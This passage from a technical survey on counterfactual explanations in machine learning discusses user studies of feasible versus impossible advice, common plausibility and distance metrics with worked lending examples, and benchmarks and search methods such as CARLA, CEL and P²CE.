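| Questions on which CARE scored significantly better | All six | Only the two about the number and variety of suggestions |

CARE had the same advantages of order and number in both halves, so those advantages can't easily explain why participants rated its suggestions as more realistic only for the school course. The difference may be because people object to advice to become younger but accept advice to become older, which takes no effort. Spreitzer and colleagues suggest this too, but point out that the data sets also differ in their number of features and in how serious the decision seems.

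Domnich and colleagues' 2024 data set, CounterEval, deliberately includes impossible changes. They wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual methods and altered some to cover a wider range of quality. One suggestion changed a person's place of birth, and others lowered someone's level of education. In some scenarios, linked features such as hours studied and average grade moved in conflicting directions.

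The researchers recruited 206 people online, who rated every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Average feasibility ratings ranged from 1.34 to 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 6, so people saw large differences between scenarios. The researchers removed ten people who showed at least three signs of carelessness, one of which was rating a change of birthplace as feasible. This could make the remaining participants look slightly better at spotting impossible advice than people in general.

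A later analysis by Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found that feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness, the next strongest predictor. All seven qualities together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five explained 58%.

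Some of this link comes from the survey's wording, which defined satisfaction as whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and trust as the belief that the changes would bring that outcome about. Someone who doubts that a change would work can hardly be satisfied in this sense. Participants also rated all of a scenario's qualities together, so their general impression of it probably influenced every answer. CounterEval shows that people dislike advice they consider infeasible, but not whether such advice makes them trust the model less or misunderstand it.

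### When the algorithm doesn't know what matters

A counterfactual can satisfy every rule in the data and still be bad advice for someone if the data leave out their circumstances. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied this in three online experiments.

Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a schedule covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted. The students urgently needed the money, so participants earned a larger bonus for a plan that took fewer semesters. Neither the model nor the algorithm that produced the explanations took the schedule into account.

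The first experiment compared the nearest accepted set of skills with reason codes, which are a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most to the decision. The courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters for half the tasks and took three for the other half, although another successful plan took only two. Of the 118 people who completed the experiment, 100 passed the attention checks.

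| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters when the schedule suited the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

The difference in acceptance was not significant, but the other three differences were. Most participants followed the counterfactual, even when the schedule they were shown allowed a faster plan. Participants given reason codes had to make their own plan and considered time more often when doing so.

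The second experiment added each skill's relative importance to the list, which made no significant difference. In the third, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw reason codes, but still took longer when the schedule didn't suit the suggestions.

As in the Alien Zoo, the data contained every possible combination of features, in this case skills and stars, so a plausibility constraint would have changed nothing. The slow counterfactuals were also possible and reachable. The experiments show that people tend to follow specific advice even when they have information that the algorithm lacks, which makes it more important that the advice be feasible. But when the bank or employer knows little about someone's circumstances, a list of reasons may help her more than specific advice.

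### Ranges instead of single points

An explanation can also leave people more choice by giving a range of values for each feature. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested these interval counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Each person saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

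Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The single-counterfactual group also did better, but not significantly (*p* = 0.079), and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. In a second task, no explanation significantly helped people predict the model's output.

In a third task, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The researchers treat reliance on the model as a sign of trust. Relying on the model was usually sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates.

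The study did not vary feasibility, and when features depend on each other, ranges can include infeasible combinations. For the invented lender's refused applicant, an interval counterfactual could give an income of £3,100 to £3,500 and a limit of £2,900 to £3,500. The model would approve every combination in these ranges, but an income of £3,500 with a limit of £2,900 leaves a gap of £600, three times the widest gap in the records.

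### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have compared possible and impossible counterfactuals, with everything else equal, by measuring what people learned or how far they then trusted the model. The study of CARE and CounterEval collected only opinions. Gajcin and Dusparic removed impossible counterfactuals before their later RACCER study. Some of the images that helped people find the flawed Space Invaders agent broke the game's rules, but Olson and colleagues did not compare them with corrected versions. More generally, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* by Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues describes the effect of counterfactuals on trust and learning as still uncertain.

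A small change to the Alien Zoo would make the test possible. Suppose plants 2 and 5 grow in the same bed, which produces only six leaves per round. The player in the earlier example chose four leaves of plant 2 and two of plant 5, which uses up the bed. Two counterfactuals would give her the same growth rate:

| Counterfactual | Plants changed | Leaves changed | Leaves needed from the shared bed |
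|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 4 falls from 4 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 6, possible |
| Plant 5 rises from 2 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 8, impossible |

One group would see the possible change and another the impossible one. Both changes alter one plant by two leaves, so neither distance nor sparsity could explain a difference between the groups. The researchers would have to vary the rule between games, making each change impossible in half of them, to keep the choice of plant from affecting the result. A third group without counterfactuals would show whether impossible ones hinder learning or merely help less than possible ones.

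The player still learns from the impossible counterfactual that plant 5 matters to the model. But she may then cut plant 2 to two leaves to make room for four of plant 5, which lowers the growth rate because it depends on plant 2. An impossible suggestion might therefore help players predict the growth rate for new diets and still lead to smaller packs, so the experiment should measure prediction accuracy and pack size separately.

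The researchers would need to measure trust through behaviour as well as a questionnaire. They could record how often players follow a possible suggestion after seeing an impossible one, and compare this with players who have seen only possible suggestions. They should also tell half the players about the shared bed at the start. Those players could recognise an impossible suggestion at once and might stop trusting later advice, while the others would discover that a suggestion was impossible only when they tried to follow it.

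The study would need about 64 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with the 40 and 34 in the original analysis. It would also need a version about loans or school courses, because people who know a subject may reject an impossible suggestion that someone playing an alien zookeeper would accept.

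## How feasibility is measured and what it costs in closeness

Researchers running an experiment on feasible advice need a way to tell which counterfactuals are feasible. In the altered Alien Zoo, they could just add up the leaves from the shared bed. Few data sets have such a simple rule, so researchers use scores, and which counterfactual ranks best often depends on the score.

To see how the common scores work, suppose the invented lender has records of 21 applicants, with monthly incomes from £2,000 to £4,000 in steps of £100, and each applicant's credit limit equals their income. The median absolute deviation is then £500 for both features, as before. Suppose also that the law forbids a credit limit above monthly income. The model still approves anyone for whom twice the income plus the limit is at least £9,100, so it accepts the ten applicants who earn £3,100 or more. The refused applicant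 has an income and a credit limit of £2,500 each, and all four counterfactuals in the table are valid.

| Income | Credit limit | Distance from factual | Features changed | Distance to nearest accepted record | Local outlier factor | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,300 | £2,500 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 | Yes |
| £3,100 | £2,900 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | Yes |
| £3,000 | £3,100 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
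| £3,100 | £3,100 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

### Validity, distance and number of changes

The validity rate is the share of counterfactuals that get the desired output *y'*:

$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'_i\bigr]$$

Suppose ten people ask for a counterfactual, a method returns eight, and six of these are valid. The validity rate is 60% if the denominator *N* counts requests and 75% if it counts returned counterfactuals. *CONFEX* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by also reporting a failure rate, the share of runs in which the method returns nothing.

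Two further measures compare the counterfactual with the factual:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{s_k}\qquad\qquad \text{changes}=\sum_k\mathbf{1}\bigl[x_k\neq x'_k\bigr]$$

The spread *s* can be the median absolute deviation, the standard deviation or the range, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the lender adds one applicant with an income of £3,000 and a limit of £7,000. The range of limits grows from £2,000 to £5,000, but their median absolute deviation rises only to £550. The refused applicant could get the loan by raising her income by £800 or her limit by £1,600. Dividing by the median absolute deviation gives distances of 1.6 for the income change and 2.9 for the limit change, so the income change is closer. The limit change is closer if the range is used, because the distances are then 0.40 for income and 0.32 for the limit.

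Counting changes gives a £1 raise the same weight as a £1,000 raise. The total also depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. This matters for methods such as REVISE, whose decoder slightly alters almost every value.

### Closeness to recorded cases

The distance to the nearest data of the target class is

$$\min_{j\,:\,f(x_j)=y'}d(x',x_j)$$

Researchers often average this distance over several neighbours. The illegal counterfactual in the table scores better on this measure than the legal one with an income of £3,100 and a limit of £2,900, because it is 0.2 from an accepted record.

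A related score, yNN, looks at the *k* recorded cases nearest to each of *n* valid counterfactuals and gives the share that the model also accepts:

$$\text{yNN}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in \text{kNN}(x'_i)}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_j)=y'\bigr]$$

yNN doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are. With an income of £9,000 and a limit of £5,000, the lender's five nearest records all belong to accepted applicants, so yNN is a perfect 1, even though the nearest record is at a distance of 12.

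The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x')}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x')}\qquad \rho_k(x)=\Bigl[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\bigl(d_k(o),\,d(x,o)\bigr)\Bigr]^{-1}$$

Here *N* is the set of the *k* nearest records and *d*ₖ(*o*) is the distance from record *o* to its own *k*-th neighbour. With *k* = 2, a record in the middle of the lender's data is 0.4 from both its neighbours, so its density ρ is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The closest counterfactual is 1.6 from its nearest records, so its density is 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625 and its local outlier factor is 2.5 ÷ 0.625 = 4.

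According to *ExDBSCAN* (2026), researchers usually treat a score above 1.5 as a sign of an outlier. That threshold accepts the illegal counterfactual, which has a score of 1, and rejects the closest counterfactual, which is rare but reachable. A density score measures how common similar cases are, so it accepts impossible cases that resemble common ones and rejects real cases that are rare.

The score also depends on how far apart nearby records are. If a few rich applicants have incomes £10,000 apart, a counterfactual another £10,000 away can still score about 1. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a record counts as an outlier, points out that the score can change abruptly as a record moves. Even moving an outlier to the nearest ordinary record doesn't guarantee an ordinary score.

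Distance can also be misleading when used to measure how clearly a counterfactual belongs to its new class. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines one such measure, which can favor counterfactuals near the decision boundary, where the class is least clear. The paper suggests relying more on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

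### Scores from autoencoders

IM1, which Kareem and colleagues used to rate digits, and a companion score, IM2, come from *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019). They use one autoencoder trained on the target class, *A*ₜ, one trained on the original class, *A*ₒ, and one trained on all classes, *A*:

$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-A_t(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-A_o(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}\qquad \text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert A_t(x')-A(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

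Lower is better for both, and ε only prevents division by zero. Suppose a counterfactual changes an image of a nine into a seven, and the autoencoder for sevens reconstructs it with an error of 4 and the one for nines with an error of 5. IM1 is then 0.8. An image of random noise with errors of 40 and 50 also scores 0.8, because IM1 depends only on the ratio of the two errors.

IM2 divides the difference between the two redrawn images by the sum of the counterfactual's pixel values. If the difference is 2 and the sum is 100, the score is 0.02. A digit with the same difference but twice as much ink scores 0.01, so IM2 favors bold digits. IM2 also doesn't compare either redrawn image with the counterfactual, so a smudge gets a perfect 0 if both autoencoders turn it into the same clean seven. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, nevertheless treats a low IM2 as a sign that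 the counterfactual fits both the data in general and the target class.

Mahajan and colleagues reported better IM1 and IM2 scores for one of their methods than for the other methods they compared it with, then examined the components of the scores. The two errors in IM1 averaged 3.37 and 3.32, so the autoencoder for the target class did no better on average than the one for the original class. They could not explain why their method scored much better on IM2, because they had taken the other methods' scores from the 2019 paper, which did not report the components.

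### Counting broken rules

If *C* is the set of inputs that break no rule, the rate of rule violations is

$$\text{violations}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[x'_i\notin C\bigr]$$

Of the lender's four counterfactuals, 25% break a rule. Markou and colleagues instead report the share that satisfy the rules, which they call the feasibility score. Other studies count broken rules per counterfactual, but the average can be the same even when the share that break a rule differs. If one of three counterfactuals breaks three rules and the other two break none, the average is one, the same as if each broke one. The share that break a rule is 33% in the first case and 100% in the second.

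The violation rate is the only common score that would detect the lender's illegal counterfactual, but only if someone has included the law in the list of rules. A rate of zero may just mean that the list is incomplete.

### CARLA and later benchmarks

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods on the Adult census data, Give Me Some Credit, and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table gives some of the results for a neural network. AR-LIME applies Actionable Recourse to a linear approximation of the model. CLUE searches an autoencoder's codes for inputs that the model classifies with confidence.

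| Method | Adult: valid | Adult: yNN | Adult: fixed features changed | Credit: valid | Credit: yNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 28% | 0.62 | 0.14 | 7% | 0.89 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 50% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.58 |
| CLUE | 100% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 93% | 1.00 |
| FACE | 99% | 0.65 | 1.45 | 100% | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 100% | 0.20 | 1.33 | 100% | 1.00 |

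REVISE had the worst yNN score of these six methods on the Adult data and tied for the best on the credit data. Its Adult score rose from 0.20 to 0.62 when the model was a logistic regression. High scores are also easier to get on the credit data, where most neighbourhoods are favourable because 93% of people have the good outcome.

The third column counts changes to age, sex and race, which the researchers had declared fixed. CLUE, FACE and REVISE learn or use the dependence between features, but each changed more than one of them per counterfactual on average. Some of the implementations had limited ways to hold a feature fixed, so these changes may be due as much to the software as to the methods themselves. Even so, the results show that a method that keeps counterfactuals close to the data still needs an explicit rule to hold features fixed.

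Earlier comparisons were weakened because each study used its own data splits, models and definitions. *CEL*, the 2026 benchmark, ran 14 methods on 18 data sets with the same models and preprocessing, and again no method was best on every measure. CADEX, which adapts a search for adversarial examples, produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE the sparsest. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, the flow-based method by Wielopolski and colleagues, combined high validity with high estimated density. AReS, which looks for one rule that helps a whole population, reached a validity of only 0.17 on the Adult data.

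PPCEF had an advantage on density because the benchmark measured density with the same type of model that PPCEF uses in its search. PPCEF and the benchmark also share researchers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that new methods generally tend to score best on the measures they were designed for, and that there are no clear guidelines for evaluation beyond checking validity.

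Two measures of the same quality can disagree. Brughmans and colleagues compared eight methods on ten data sets in their 2021 preprint on NICE. One method, SEDC, replaces feature values with the average or most common value in the data. For neural networks, SEDC had the lowest autoencoder error in 32.5% of cases, more often than any other method. It was best on distance to the five nearest records in only 4.2% of cases, less often than any other method. Average values are probably easy for an autoencoder to reproduce, even when no real person has all of them at once.

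A ranking of methods can reverse completely depending on which quality is measured. In the tests by Bobek and colleagues, the method of Wachter and colleagues was at opposite ends of the rankings for plausibility and diversity.

### Failed searches and flattering averages

Averaging distance over only the successful searches favors methods that fail on difficult cases. Suppose one method finds counterfactuals for all ten of a bank's refused applicants, at an average distance of 2.0, and another finds them for only the five easiest cases, at an average of 1.2. The second method has the lower average, even though the first may average 1.0 on those same five cases and 3.0 on the rest. CARLA computes yNN only over valid counterfactuals, so AR-LIME's 0.89 on the credit data covers only 7% of the people who needed one.

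Including invalid counterfactuals in the average can be just as misleading. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) compared five methods on 60 patients and measured proximity on a scale where 1 means no change.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA-CF, the new method | 1.000 | 2.37 | 0.900 |
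| NICE | 1.000 | 11.87 | 0.900 |
| Nearest record with the target output | 1.000 | 55.68 | 0.781 |
| DiCE | 0.333 | | 0.917 |

DiCE has the best proximity because two-thirds of its results stayed close to the original without changing the diagnosis. The researchers multiply proximity by validity, which lowers DiCE's figure to 0.305. This shows the effect of these failures, but it counts each one as having a proximity of zero. Comparing the methods only on cases they all solved would be clearer.

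The study also used its own simplified version of DiCE, and the method it labels "FACE" picks the nearest record without searching for a path. The study didn't measure plausibility numerically, so its results can't show how much the new method's sparsity reduced plausibility.

Combining all the measures into one score also hides failures. In *ACE* (unrelated to the image method of that name), Guerrero and Rojas (2025) give weights of 35% to the number of queries to the model, 25% to distance, 15% to sparsity, and 12.5% each to validity and a score based on the local outlier factor. They ran each method 100 times on the same case. On one case from their blood data, MOC, an evolutionary search, got the best total score even though it succeeded in only 66% of runs. On a case from another data set, MOC succeeded in 13% of runs and still scored better than two methods that succeeded in every run.

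Brughmans and colleagues give a method the worst rank whenever its search fails. This stops methods from ranking better by failing on hard cases, but it mixes the quality of a method's answers with its coverage, the share of cases it answers. With random forests, SEDC answered 69% of cases and had the sparsest answer, sometimes tied, in 57% of those. With its failures counted, its average rank for sparsity was only 4.12 out of 8. Comparing only the cases that all eight methods answered would have left a small sample of mostly easy ones, so readers need each method's coverage as well as its scores.

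### Trading distance for plausibility

How much extra distance a plausible counterfactual requires depends on the data. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compared a plausibility-focused method with M-CELS on TwoLeadECG, a set of heart recordings. The plausibility-focused method's counterfactuals were about six times farther from the originals than those from M-CELS, but about 19 times better on the study's main plausibility measure, a distance that allows for stretching in time. Both methods produced valid counterfactuals in at least 97% of cases, so failures explain little of the difference.

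When two measures conflict, one can keep all the Pareto-optimal candidates, which together form the Pareto front. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The table lists five valid counterfactuals for the lender's refused applicant.

| Candidate | Income | Credit limit | Distance from factual | Distance to nearest accepted record | On the front |
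|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3,300 | £2,500 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| B | £3,300 | £2,600 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| C | £3,100 | £2,900 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | £3,100 | £3,100 | 2.4 | 0 | Yes |
| E | £3,200 | £2,900 | 2.2 | 0.6 | No |

C is better than E on both measures, so nobody who cares only about these two would choose E. Each of the other four is a reasonable choice under some preference, and which one a method returns depends on how it combines the measures.

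| Way of choosing | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: distance from factual + *w* × distance to nearest accepted record | *w* = 0.2 | A |
| | *w* = 0.5 | C |
| | *w* = 2 | D |
| Hard threshold on distance to nearest accepted record, then the closest | At most 1.5 | B |
| | At most 0.5 | C |
| | At most 0.3 | D |
| Full front | None needed | A, B, C and D |

No weight makes the weighted sum return B, because B has a lower total than A only if *w* is above 1, and a lower total than C only if *w* is below 0.2. A weighted sum always misses candidates that lie in a dent in the front, as B does, and a small change in the weight can change the result from A to C.

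A threshold can return any of the four and is easier to explain, but a strict threshold can exclude many real cases. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) penalises counterfactuals whose estimated density is below the median for the training data, and half of the training records are also below that median.

Given the full front, the applicant can choose for herself, and she may know that her card company won't raise her limit. If she wants a single suggestion, one option is the candidate nearest to an ideal point that combines the best value of each measure. Here that point is (1.6, 0), and the nearest candidate is C. Measuring distance this way again assumes that one unit of each measure matters equally.

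### How P²CE searches for the front

de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search for a Pareto front among plausible counterfactuals. Their three measures are the average change in numerical features, the largest single change and the number of features changed. Plausibility is a requirement instead of a fourth measure. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separate records from one another, decides whether a candidate is an outlier. An unusual record takes few splits to separate, so a short path through the trees marks it as an outlier.

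P²CE searches a grid of permitted values for each feature. Ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so it uses branch and bound, which builds candidates step by step and skips groups that cannot contain an answer.

1. Start with the factual and change one feature at a time, trying small changes first.
2. If the model accepts a candidate, check it with the isolation forest and keep it if it is not an outlier. If it is one, continue, because another change may bring it back among the data.
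3. Abandon a branch if a counterfactual already found is at least as good on all three measures. Further changes can only make the branch worse.
4. Abandon it if the candidate already has more changes than the user allows.
5. Abandon it if the remaining features can't raise the model's output to the threshold.
6. Abandon it if the forest would call the candidate an outlier whatever values the remaining features took.

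For the fifth step, P²CE estimates the highest output still possible from Shapley values, which divide the model's output among the features:

$$\bar f=f(x)-\sum_{i\in O}\phi_i(x)+\sum_{i\in O}\bar\phi_i$$

Here *O* is the set of features that may still change, φ is a feature's present contribution, and φ̄ is the largest contribution it makes for anyone in a large sample. Suppose the output is 0.32 and the features in *O* now contribute −0.05 but could contribute 0.10. The estimate is 0.32 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.47, below a threshold of 0.5, so the search abandons the branch. The formula omits how the fixed features' contributions shift when others change. The estimate can therefore be too low, causing the search to abandon a branch that contains a valid counterfactual, so the front may be incomplete even on the grid.

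The outlier check has to happen during the search, as with the rules of Connect Four. If the lender's search minimises only distance but checks each candidate as it goes, it rejects A and B and finds C.

The researchers compared P²CE with its predecessor, MAPOCAM, which runs a similar search without the outlier check, on 50 people from each of three data sets. With logistic regression, and when the search minimised only the average change, the check made no difference to distance on German credit records and raised it by less than 1% on Taiwanese credit card records. On the Adult data, it raised the average distance by 24%, from 0.138 to 0.171, and reduced the share of outliers from 16% to 2%.

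They scored each front by its hypervolume over all three measures, which is the share of the space between the best and worst values that the front dominates. If the lender's two measures are scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the five candidates, the front has a hypervolume of 0.41, nearly all of it from C. The table gives the results for a neural network.

| Data set | Hypervolume: MAPOCAM | P²CE | DiCE | Outliers: MAPOCAM | P²CE | DiCE |
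|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Taiwan | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 11% | 1% | 93% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 58% | 11% | 87% |

P²CE greatly reduced outliers with little loss of hypervolume. It was also faster than MAPOCAM, taking 0.8 seconds per person on the Taiwan data compared with 119 for MAPOCAM. Hypervolume reflects only the three kinds of distance, so a higher value does not mean the front is more plausible.

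The researchers counted outliers with a second detector, fitted to separate data. It was also a kind of isolation forest, and this similarity favours P²CE. They set the detectors to treat 5% of records as outliers, so on the Taiwan data P²CE's counterfactuals looked less unusual than real clients. The search may be avoiding rare but real combinations. The results tables don't show how many people received no counterfactual.

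An example from the Adult data shows how much the outlier check misses. For an unmarried person who works 30 hours a week and has no degree, DiCE suggested a 97-hour week in two of its four counterfactuals. P²CE offered three plausible alternatives, all requiring the person to marry. One also added a degree without changing the person's age.

### Predicting whether a nearby counterfactual exists

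The cost of a feasible counterfactual depends on the model as well as on the search. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, tested whether two distances predict how easily a model's output changes:

$$d_{\text{bd}}(z)\approx\frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert_2+\varepsilon}\qquad r_k(z)=\text{distance from }z\text{ to the }k\text{-th nearest case of the target class}$$

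The first estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing *g*, the gap between the scores of the two leading classes, by how fast *g* changes. The second measures local support, with *k* = 20 in the main tests. The lender's applicant is 1,600 points short of approval, and the score changes by √5 points per pound in the steepest direction, so the boundary is £716 away in a straight line. The nearest accepted record is £849 away.

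The researchers used networks already trained to turn images or text into lists of numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They then searched within a fixed radius of each case for a point with a different output. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy could differ greatly in how often this search succeeded.

| Data | Networks compared | Gap in accuracy | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|
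| Drawn shapes | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| Film reviews | BERT and RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| MNIST digits | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
| Film posters with plots | CLIP and SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

The two networks in a pair may use different scales, so the same radius could be a large step for one and a small step for the other. Retraining only the classifier avoids this problem, so it gives stronger evidence. On film reviews, different classifiers on top of BERT had almost the same accuracy, but their success rates varied by 33 points. For one combination of networks on the film posters, success rates varied by 59 points and accuracy by only 2.

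Distance to the boundary predicted success and the size of the change much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further. The first result partly follows from the method, because a search with a fixed radius can't cross a boundary outside that radius. The second is more informative because the main search did not use support. The researchers also separated output changes that ended near cases of the target class from those that ended in sparse regions, and only the first kind counts as a supported counterfactual.

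When they added a pull towards such cases, the search turned an eight into a three, which the ordinary search had failed to do. They had also rescaled the step size and the radius, so the pull may not fully explain the success. All these points are lists of numbers inside a network, and a supported point may not match any real image or text.

### The cases compared

Pawelczyk and colleagues left causal methods out of CARLA because such methods usually need the true causal graph. Every method in the eight cases is similarly limited, because it can guarantee only what its rules, records or equations cover.

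| Case | Kind of dependence | Knowledge required | Guarantee given | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Hard rules: gravity and turn order | All the rules of the game | The board is possible | The board cannot follow from the present one |
| Chess and grid games | Order of moves | A simulator and the starting position | Permitted actions can lead to the result | No answer within the search limit, or a simulated opponent who plays too weakly |
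| Salary and savings | Cause and effect | Causal equations, or a causal graph and data | The action works if the equations are right and nothing else changes | A small error in an equation or a reversed arrow gets the applicant refused |
| Credit records | Correlation | Many records and a model of their distribution | At most, a high estimated density | Contradictory records pass, and rare applicants get no suitable advice |
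| Retrieval | Whatever links the records contain | Accurate records | An unchanged record has occurred at least once | The record is far away, out of reach or reveals someone's data |
| Email campaigns | Expert rules and learned relations | Experts, data or both | Every listed rule holds with a solver, none for certain with penalties | A rule is missing or mistaken, or its penalty is too small |
| Handwritten digits | Pixels that together form strokes | A generator, or access to the model's gradients | None, though the image usually looks realistic or suits the model's own idea of the class | A realistic image hides how the model behaves |
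| Alien Zoo | None, because the features were independent | Training records | The combination is in the training data | Extra changes make it harder to see what matters |
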